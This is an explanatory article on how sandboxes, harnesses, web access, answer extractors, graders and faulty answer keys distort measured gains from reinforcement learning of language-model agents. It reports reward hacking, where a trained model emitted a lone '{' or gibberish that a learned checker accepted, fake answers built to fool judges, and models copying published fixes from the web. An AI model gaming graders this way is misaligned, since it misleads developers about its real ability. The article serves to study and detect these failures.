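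As resources increased to about three times the recommended amount, the share of attempts that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources now helped the agent solve tasks by letting it install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

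One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages, and under strict memory limits the sandbox runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Anthropic compared sandbox settings, not models before and after training, but the example suggests how training could matter. An agent trained in a sandbox with ample memory has had no reason to prefer the solution that uses less. In a strict sandbox, its transcripts would show installations or test runs that stop abruptly, often with the word "killed".

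Effects of this kind can be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Anthropic found that scores differed by only 1.54 points between the normal amount of memory and five times as much, using 227 problems with ten attempts each. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer with one run per setting could not reliably detect a difference of 1.54 points.

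Infrastructure faults can also look like effects of training. Du and colleagues compared four sets of training tasks and evaluated the same starting model once for each. The four scores spanned 2.4 points because the evaluations ran under different loads and a task lost to a harness failure counted as a wrong answer. When they counted only tasks that had run, the spread shrank to 0.8 points. In another run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150, and only 60 of the 172 attempts had reached the grader. The team traced the failure to the way the tasks were set up, though the score might have fallen in the same way if training had ruined the model.

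### Another search index, or the live web

Developers often train search agents on a fixed collection of documents, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia. The search tool returns short passages and gives the same results each time for the same query. If the agent is then evaluated on the live web, its searches return long pages, advertisements and newer facts, and a page may disappear between two runs. Queries that worked well in training may find little of use. The agent may then keep rephrasing the same query, or give an answer that none of the retrieved pages supports. It may also find a fact that is correct today but does not match an older answer key.

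A stable score after such a change doesn't prove that the agent searches well. Verma points out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one uses its search results and the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory. Replacing the index would hardly affect the second agent.

Web access can raise a score too, because the solutions to many benchmark problems are online. Cursor, which makes a code editor, examined transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. In 63% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, which can contain the fix. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

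The restrictions widened the gap between the two models from 12.4 to 19.0 points, so web access and version history had raised the two scores by different amounts. Cursor restricted both kinds of access at once, so these figures don't separate their effects. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Still, a developer who trains an agent offline and evaluates it online risks mistaking copied fixes for better programming.

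### From one harness to another

Moving an agent to a different harness can change its tools, prompt, result lengths and limits all at once. A lower score then has two possible explanations. In an interface failure, the agent could do the task, but a problem with a call, a result or a limit prevents it. In a failure to generalise, the agent receives everything it needs and still can't apply what it learned. The invented test-log case involves both, since the harness hid the error but a more adaptable agent would have asked for the last lines. Restoring one detail at a time would show how much each contributes, but most published comparisons replace the whole harness.

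*CoTrace* (2026) tested three versions of a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, using a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. The untrained version solved 34.7% of the bugs, a version with supervised training solved 24.7%, and a version with reinforcement learning solved 36.7%. The supervised version solved 35.0% when it ran in a harness developed alongside it, and the number of attempts that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64.

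Much of the apparent damage therefore came from pairing that model with mini-swe-agent. The missing fixes point to an interface problem, though a model that gave up because it couldn't solve the bug would also produce no fix. The results also don't show that the supervised version had caught up with the untrained one, because all three versions improved with the harnesses chosen for them, so the untrained model's comparable score is higher than 34.7%.

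Du and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to test another team's model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, and the model it was trained from. The training combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning.

| Harness | Before the team's training | After it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.4% | 66.8% | +3.4 |
| OpenHands SDK | 67.4% | 67.0% | −0.4 |
| OpenCode | 60.6% | 64.8% | +4.2 |

KAT-Coder's developers report their results in Claude Code, but someone who tested the model only in OpenHands SDK would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. Du and colleagues see this as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another, though they can't isolate the cause. The evidence is weaker than it first appears because the gain was largest in OpenCode, whereas a model simply tied to its developers' harness should gain most there. And the 3.8-point difference between the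 gains in Claude Code and OpenHands SDK is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs of one set-up.

Du and colleagues' own models gained 6.4 points in OpenHands SDK, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode. They trained a separate model in each harness and tested it in that same harness, so these results don't measure transfer between harnesses.

Some evidence suggests that training itself makes models more sensitive to the harness. *DCAS* (2026) studies supervised training on examples that include planning, and found that every untrained model's scores varied less between harnesses than any trained model's. In the notation used earlier, c(M1) differed from c(M0). Different turn limits can't explain this, because all harnesses allowed 100 turns. But a model that solves few problems in any harness has less room to vary, so higher scores after training could account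 for part of the difference. *DCAS* also reports that planning skills carried over to harnesses the model had never used in training, so a model can evidently learn general skills even though its score still depends on the harness.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled test of whether practice in several harnesses helps. They started with a supervised-trained version of Qwen3-8B and applied reinforcement learning using a fixed set of 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses. They then evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified in those four harnesses and in a minimal one that was not used in training.

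They trained one model with advantages calculated separately for each harness and another with advantages calculated across all four. The choice matters when every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B. Separate calculation then gives every attempt an advantage of 0, while pooled calculation reinforces the attempts in A and discourages those in B. Pooling gives the model more to learn from, but it could also teach habits that only suit A.

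| Comparison with the starting model | Separate advantages | Pooled advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the four training harnesses | +0.48 points | +0.77 points |
| Gain in the unseen harness | −0.03 points | +0.13 points |

Neither gain in the unseen harness was statistically distinguishable from zero. Training had produced little improvement to carry over, so this result does not show a failure to generalise. Even for the 0.77-point gain, the confidence interval included zero after a correction for multiple comparisons. The harness made far more difference than the training did. Averaged over the models, the solve rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

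The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Le and colleagues measured how often the agents searched, edited, ran tests and so on. Changing the harness altered this mix at least 59 times as much as the pooled training did, on the measure they used. They say their analysis can't separate better problem-solving from a better fit to a particular interface. They also didn't train a comparison model in only one harness, so the study can't show whether training in several harnesses helped. Solve rates were low and the agents trained on recorded attempts, so a stronger agent training on its own fresh attempts might behave differently.

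*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* tests a stronger model on six outside benchmarks, using three harnesses in all but only one for each benchmark. Keeping the harness fixed makes the scores before and after training comparable. But if the gain is smaller on one benchmark than on another, either the tasks or the harness could be the cause, and separating the two would require running the same tasks in a second harness.

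## How do answer extraction and grading rules change the result?

After an attempt ends, the evaluation extracts the final answer from the model's text and normalises it, which means putting it into a standard form by stripping commas, units and spaces. The grader then compares the result with the answer key, and better graders use mathematics software to test whether two expressions are equal. For responses that no rule can grade, such as essays, developers often use a judge, which is a second language model that grades the response.

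Any of these steps can miss a right answer or accept a wrong one. An extractor that takes the last number returns 8 from "77, the sum of 8 primes". One that accepts any response containing the right number can give credit for an intermediate result. Reinforcement learning changes how a model phrases its answers, so it can change the rate of these errors along with the model's ability. Verma lists the extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero or an evaluation score won't reproduce.

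### The arithmetic of grading errors

Let a be the model's true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the evaluation misses, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w

In an invented example, training raises a model's true accuracy from 40% to 50%. It also changes how the model writes its answers, so the share of correct answers that the evaluation marks wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The evaluation accepts 5% of wrong answers both before and after training, so measured accuracy falls from 35% to 32.5%.

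before: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%

after: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 32.5%

A real gain of 10 points looks like a loss of 2.5. If m had stayed at 20%, the second score would have been 42.5%. When the error rates are constant, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − m − w, which is 0.75 here. A change in m is more dangerous because it can erase the measured gain, which happens in this example once m reaches 35%.

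A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − m − w)

For the trained model, this gives (32.5 − 5) / 55, or 50%, which is correct. But the developer has to estimate m and w separately for each version of the model by having people or a trusted judge read a sample of its responses. Using the untrained model's error rates for the trained model gives 36.7%, which makes it still look as if training did harm.

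### Three extractors on the same 500 responses

In a small GRPO test bed from June 2026, the experimenter compared three answer extractors on the same 500 responses to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The responses came from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, before GRPO training. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer between two tags. To identify the answer each response actually gave, the experimenter used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, whose labels had matched his own on 48 of 50 responses.

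The table gives each extractor's F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that are accepted, or 1 − m). The percentages are calculated from the experiment's published counts.

| Extractor | Right answers missed | Wrong answers accepted | F1 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: right number anywhere in the text | 3.6% | 15.8% | 0.813 | 38.4% |
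| Last number in the text | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Strict: only the contents of the tags | 68.6% | 0.6% | 0.473 | 9.2% |

According to the judge, 28% of the responses were right. The model scored so low under the strict extractor mainly because it often left out the tags.

The experimenter then trained the model with different rewards, using 100 problems and eight attempts at each. In one run, where the reward depended only on the tags, the share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy measured by the last-number extractor fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the change happened in the first 20 steps. Once nearly every attempt had the tags, the advantages were close to zero and nothing pushed the model back towards correct arithmetic. A reward that combined accuracy and tags, weighted 0.7 to 0.3, raised both measures.

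Another run, which used the lenient extractor to compute the reward, was a large success, a moderate success or a failure depending on the extractor used to score it. The lenient score rose by 12.1 points, from 37.7% to 49.8%, and the last-number score rose by 7.7 points. The share of responses with tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%, so the strict score could have been at most 6.2% after training, compared with roughly 10% for the untrained model.

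Training with a reward based on the strict extractor raised the strict score from 10% to 27%, but the model had mostly learned to use the required tags, which appeared in 89% of its responses by the end of training. With the last-number extractor, the trained model scored only 1.7 points higher than the untrained one.

Even the ranking of the runs depended on how the experimenter measured them.

| Extractor used as the reward | Accuracy by the judge, greedy decoding | Accuracy by last number, random sampling |
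|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Strict | 48% | 28.2% |

The run with the strict reward came first in one column and last among the trained models in the other. The columns differ in both grader and decoding, so we can't tell from the table which one changed the order. In the judge's column, which covers 50 test problems, the strict run beat the untrained model by one problem. Each run used one random seed and the model was tiny, so the rankings could easily change in a repeat, as could the experimenter's finding that the most accurate extractor didn't make the best reward. The differences between extractors on the 500 responses are more reliable, since they come from applying fixed rules to the same text.

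### Explanations, numerals and a hidden default

The same fault can affect larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, and they list six measurement errors that misled them or nearly did. They mostly compare an untrained model with one given supervised training, but the errors are not specific to that method.

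The largest error came from the extractor for multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked the model to finish with a line such as "The answer is B", but the extractor ignored that line and took the last option mentioned in the response. If a model answered B and then explained why C and D were wrong, its answer counted as D. This penalised models that gave long explanations but not terse ones. On one set of questions, the extractor gave the trained model a false lead of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the extractor looked for the requested line first.

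The required answer format could also reverse a result. All 12 trained versions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested on commonsense questions seemed to have forgotten some of what they knew, with a deficit of 3.0 points against the untrained model. When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points. On logic questions, however, the letter-only format lowered the untrained model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

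Normalisation caused a smaller error. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, but the scorer read 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5 and marked it wrong. It also turned 3,5 (three and a half) into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as right. Only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers lost credit this way, too few to matter here. But the error affects only answers that use Greek number formatting, so a model that learned to write better Greek would lose more points, and tests on English text would not reveal the problem.

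Three of the errors were unrelated to extraction. A default setting in the harness switched off the model's reasoning, so four GPUs ran for four hours testing the wrong mode. Kirouane and Petrocheilos noticed only because a fresh run of a known model gave a very different result from the stored one. They also found that 175 of 450 logic questions overlapped with their training data. The third error was that they had translated some mathematics problems with a model from the same family as the one that wrote their training examples. The untrained model scored about 5 points lower on these than on human translations, while the trained versions scored slightly higher. The trained model led by 0.6 points when the machine translations were included, but the untrained model led by 1.1 on the human translations alone.

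They now report how often a response lacks the requested answer line, which forces the extractor to search the rest of the text. Missing lines can account for much of a difference in scores. On the Greek mathematics problems, their trained Qwen model scored 83.3% and its untrained version 92.9%, but among responses that contained the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. As with truncated answers, the responses that lack the line may be to harder problems, so the second comparison probably understates the real loss.

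The share of responses missing the line also varied by chance. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the lowest-scoring run omitted the line most often, in 41% of responses compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Reinforcement learning cut the share of responses missing the line from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no such change.

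### Right answers that rules reject

Rule-based graders, or verifiers, are common in mathematics because they need little compute and rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on responses to problems from four training datasets. The reference labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and human annotators largely agreed with them. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based graders accepted were right, but the graders rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, rule-based grading can fail to match 0.5π with 90 degrees, or 180 minutes with 3 hours.

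The graders missed a larger share of right answers from stronger models. One grader missed about 8% from two reasoning models and less from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers are harder to match. This is the dangerous pattern in the invented example, where a and m rise together. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after training, so its figures don't measure how much m would rise in a training run.

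During training, the same errors also harm the model, because the update makes rejected right answers less likely, as with the unboxed 77. Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid grader, in which a small language model gave a second opinion whenever the rules rejected an answer. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 41.0% on six benchmarks before training, 55.0% after training with rules alone, and 57.3% after training with the hybrid, which took about a quarter longer. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the 2.3-point difference includes some luck, but the hybrid also did better on two other training datasets. On one of these, a general science collection, the rules rejected 53% of right answers and the hybrid did better by 3.6 points.

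### Wrong answers that models accept

Huang and colleagues next trained the small second-opinion model specifically to check answers. On stored responses that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But when they used it as the reward in training, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers got worse. The model being trained had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct.

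In the formula, w was low for the wrong answers that models normally write and high for a few strange ones. Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a reward, so the model learned to write the strange ones. A developer who measures w on ordinary responses before training can't assume it will stay the same.

The team then tested many checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Their specially trained checker accepted 35.0% of the fake answers that opened with a phrase such as a claim to know the correct result, compared with 21.7% for the same model without the training. Larger models usually accepted fewer fakes, but Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 16.6% of one kind.

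Checkers that write out their reasoning before the verdict did worse than xVerify, a family of checkers that output only the verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more chances to influence the verdict. The larger xVerify model accepted at most about 1% of fake answers of each main kind. When they used it to provide the reward in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

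A model in training doesn't always exploit a weakness in its checker, however. The small checker without special training accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, yet the model in training never took advantage of this. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have. They advise using rules where they work well, adding a checker model where they don't, and preferring one that gives its verdict directly.

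### Two judges, two standards

Questions that call for a long research report have no answer key, so a judge has to grade both the training attempts and the final evaluation. *DR Tulu* uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted sum is the score. Reward and evaluation differed most clearly in a run that skipped the usual supervised stage and started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B. That run earned the highest training reward, but it scored far lower on evaluation than the run with the full supervised stage, and lower even than a run that started with only 5% of the supervised data.

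The two earlier explanations, the judge's preferences and the choice of starting model, remain conjectures. Random variation in grading is an unlikely cause, since benchmark averages moved by 0.2 to 1.3 points when GPT-4.1 graded the same answers twice. The main method doesn't depend on one particular judge. After 1,000 steps with OpenAI models as judge and rubric writer, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 59.6, and with Qwen3-8B in both roles it reached 58.3. But that comparison started from the supervised model, so it doesn't explain the result of the run without the supervised stage.

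Other differences could have contributed. The method keeps adding criteria based on the current model's answers, so two runs can be graded on different criteria, and their rewards aren't strictly comparable. The limit on tool calls also rose from 5 in training to 10 in evaluation, and the run without supervised training used many more calls than the other. To isolate the effect of the judge, a developer could have both judges grade the same stored answers from both runs with one fixed rubric.

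### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge used in training can also change the model in ways that an average score does not show. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, in 814 runs. The models answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders included an answer key, a strong judge, and several judges of about the models' own size that saw no reference answers.

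Verdicts on individual answers had little effect on how the model answered new questions. If a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model memorised it for that question only. Even training with an accurate grader corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training without any outside knowledge.

Verdicts on a whole category had a much larger effect. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was asked about former-state capitals that it had previously known and that had not appeared in training. It said "I don't know" for 98% of them, but still named the capitals of present-day states.

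To show that the 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and edited only the verdicts on those answers.

| Rejected among the 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Editing the 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90% under a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

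The models trained with strict judges still knew most of the capitals they refused to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", these models gave the right capital in 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the cases they had refused. An evaluation that marks "I don't know" as wrong would make these refusals look like lost knowledge. Overall accuracy and refusal rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because models trained with an equally strict but random grader refused about as many known answers, spread over all categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't fix the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers.

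A string-matching rule can cause similar harm without a judge. On one dataset, exact matching rejected 37 to 39% of correct answers of all kinds. With this grading, Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced models that answered "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

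Answer style also carried over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, models trained with judges that favoured long answers gave long answers to new questions too. After training with one judge, Llama answered in full sentences. An evaluation that compares the entire response with a short reference would reject many such answers even when they contain the right fact.

These results come from short factual questions and fairly small models, trained with a penalty that kept them close to their starting point. Yue and Vance tried one task with longer responses, but the judge's rejections didn't cluster in categories, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs there.

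The choice of scoring rule can reverse a result even when every answer is graded correctly. In a made-up example, an untrained model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. After training, it answers 70, gets 55 of them right and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Its score rises from 60 to 70 under a reward scheme that gives half a point for each "I don't know", but falls from 60 to 55 under an evaluation that counts only right answers.

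## What happens when the answer key is wrong or follows another convention?

Even a perfect extractor and grader produce a wrong score if the answer key is wrong. For programming problems, the hidden tests serve as the key. The table gives an invented example of each of four common faults.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | The key gives 78 for the sum of the primes below 20 | 77 earns nothing, and an attempt that counts 1 as a prime earns credit |
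| Missing valid answers | The question asks for a number whose square is 49, and the key lists only 7 | −7 earns nothing |
| Over-demanding tests | The tests call a function by a name that the task never mentions | A working program that uses another name fails |
| Conflicting conventions | The training key rounds to whole numbers, the evaluation key to one decimal place | An answer in the form learned in training fails in evaluation |

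### A ceiling below 100%

Let e be the share of entries in the evaluation key that no right answer can match, and a the model's true accuracy. Suppose that these entries are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and that the model never earns credit on them by accident. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a

If the answer key causes a fraction e of correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e, and true gains shrink by the same factor. If e is 10%, a true rise from 60% to 80% appears as a rise from 54% to 72%, a gain of 18 points instead of 20.

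The danger is greater if the model can earn credit on flawed entries, for example because it has memorised the reference solution or makes the same mistake as the key's author. Let q be the share of flawed entries on which it gets credit, and use 0 and 1 for the model before and after training:

measured gain = (1 − e)(a1 − a0) + e(q1 − q0)

If e is 10% and true accuracy stays at 80%, increasing q from 0 to 50% raises the score from 72% to 77%. The developer sees a 5-point gain although the model has not improved at the task.

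### Why a flat curve can mislead

As a model improves, flawed entries in the answer key make up a growing share of its failures. If a fraction e of the entries are flawed and the model passes none of them, that share is e / (1 − S), where S is its measured score. When 10% of entries are flawed, they account for 22% of the failures at a score of 54%, and for 67% at a score of 85%. At 85%, the model can gain at most 5 more points, because its highest possible score is 90%.

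Suppose the score rises from 84% to 87% over a long stretch of training, while true accuracy rises from about 93% to 97%. The model has halved its failures on the sound problems, but the developer may conclude from the score that training has reached a plateau.

Flawed entries may also be more common among hard problems, where the key's author is more likely to make a mistake. Suppose a test has 100 problems and 10 wrong entries, all among the 40 problems that the untrained model can't solve. The untrained model scores 60%, and the wrong entries don't affect its score. Training then teaches it to solve half of those 40 problems, including 5 with wrong entries, so its score rises to 75% instead of 80%. The measured gain shrinks by a quarter, although only a tenth of the key is wrong.

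### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress. To solve a problem, a model must write a fix that passes hidden tests, which accompanied the original repair of the bug. Three experts had already reviewed each candidate problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024.

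OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task involves adding Python type hints to a diagram, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task is based on a repair that fixed three bugs in a mathematics function. The tests cover all three bugs, but the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

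The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3, one of its older models, had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and flawed problems are more common among those a model fails. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the flawed share of the benchmark is about 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The tests for those 362 evidently accept some solutions, since o3 usually passed, but they may also accept wrong ones, and auditing the 138 can't reveal that.

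If no model could pass any of the 82, the maximum possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score. Faulty tests could therefore explain much of the slowdown. But models can still pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release history. OpenAI also got every frontier model it tested to reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text. On problems like these, a higher score can come from memory, which raises q rather than a.

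### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, the only ones reviewed further. A review by AI agents, supervised by a researcher, classed 200 of them as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each of the 286, and this review classed 249 as broken.

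OpenAI divided both counts by all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% and 34.1%, and summarised them as about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, these percentages describe the whole public set. But OpenAI counted the 445 unflagged tasks as sound without a closer look, so the percentages leave out any faulty tasks that the filter missed.

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. The best pass rate was already 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks are not broken, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, but this was the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. That is about 30 and 69 tasks, too few to explain all those passes. Memorised solutions or copied fixes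 may account for some of the rest. Cursor found models copying published fixes in transcripts from this benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a lower figure from one person's audit of the whole set, which classed 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. The two audits agree more closely if we leave out the tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, which lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23% and 25%.

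### FrontierMath

Experts can also underestimate how many errors their own answer key contains. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow.

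Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. The share affected was similar in the main set (128 of 300) and the hardest tier (19 of 50).

This review covered the whole benchmark rather than a sample of failures. The 42% counts every problem that needed a change, whether or not a given model would have solved it, so it doesn't measure how many points models had been losing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports higher scores for all models, with similar rankings. So the old version was still useful for comparing models, but its scores can't serve as baselines for the new one.

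### A convention learned in training

Two answer keys can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a developer trains a model on physics problems whose key rounds every answer to a whole number. The evaluation key rounds to one decimal place, and neither prompt mentions rounding. Of the 100 evaluation problems, 60 have whole-number answers and 40 have answers such as 12.4 seconds.

Before training, the model solves half of the problems in each group and doesn't round decimal answers. In training, it is rewarded for answering 12 but not 12.4, so it learns to round. It also gets better at physics and solves 65% of each group. The table shows how the model would score on the 100 problems before and after training under each answer key.

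| | Training key | Evaluation key |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 50% |
| Trained model | 65% | 39% |
| Gain | +35 points | −11 points |

The true gain is 15 points. The training key exaggerates it because the untrained model got no credit for 20 correct decimals, while the evaluation key hides it because the trained model loses credit for 26 correct answers by rounding them. An audit of either key would find no errors, but the transcripts would show the model correctly working out 12.4 and then giving 12 as its final answer. Units and the form of an expression can cause the same problem, for example if one key uses metres and the other centimetres.

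A learned convention is especially likely to affect an evaluation because it applies to every question. Yue and Vance give the same reason for why answer style spreads to new questions.

### How a wrong key affects training

During training, a wrong entry in the answer key can teach the model a wrong answer or keep it from learning from the problem at all. Suppose the key gives 78 for the prime-number problem, whose correct answer is 77, and the model's four attempts end in 77, 77, 77 and 78. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are about −0.6 for each correct attempt and +1.7 for the wrong one, and the update pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If all four attempts end in 77, every reward is 0, and the model learns nothing from a problem it has solved. Tests that require an unstated function name usually have this second effect, because no attempt passes.

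Random grading errors are easier to analyse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that if errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they scale the training signal by 1 − m − w, the same factor that shrinks a measured gain. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that noise mainly slows learning as long as this factor is positive. At zero, training has no preferred direction, and below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

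*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training tolerated considerable verifier error. When the verifier rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the average unit-test reward peaked at 0.892. With both rates at 30%, the peak was 0.869, and with both at 50%, where a verdict carries no information, it was 0.781. Nearly all the settings had a single run, and each peak is a run's best evaluation, which makes an unstable run look better than it was.

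Unlike random noise, a wrong answer key repeats the same error every time a problem comes up. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, simulated this by replacing reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the 2,048 training problems left test results close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70% corruption, but Llama models in those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse from 50% onwards.

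On mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so the wrong labels could not be detected from the reward curve. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. After they trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and examples of worked reasoning, reinforcement learning improved it even with 70% of the labels wrong.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is much less reassuring. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset from Shao and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training on entirely incorrect labels performed within 5% of training on clean ones. At least 16% of the supposedly incorrect labels were right. Some had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the grader didn't recognise an equivalent form.

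Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems with wrong labels. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10% lower than with clean data, and no better than if they had rewarded it just for boxing an answer. Yet its average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, because the wrong labels were mistakes that the model already tended to make before this training.

The papers conflict partly because they define tolerance differently. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5% with a tenth of the labels wrong, which could easily count as "close to clean". Qwen still improved on the untrained model with 70% of the labels wrong, but that is a weaker result than matching clean data. Rahman and colleagues also produced their wrong labels much as Shao and colleagues did, so some of Rahman's "wrong" labels may have been right too. But the disagreement about heavy noise is real, since Zhu and Kang's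 model belongs to the family that Rahman and colleagues found most tolerant.

Evidence for corrections to the training algorithm is also mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses estimated error rates to adjust the reward or the update, and reports improvements with both artificial and real grader errors. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections with half the labels wrong and found no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rate. They argue that the method assumes errors are random and independent, whereas errors in an answer key depend on the question.

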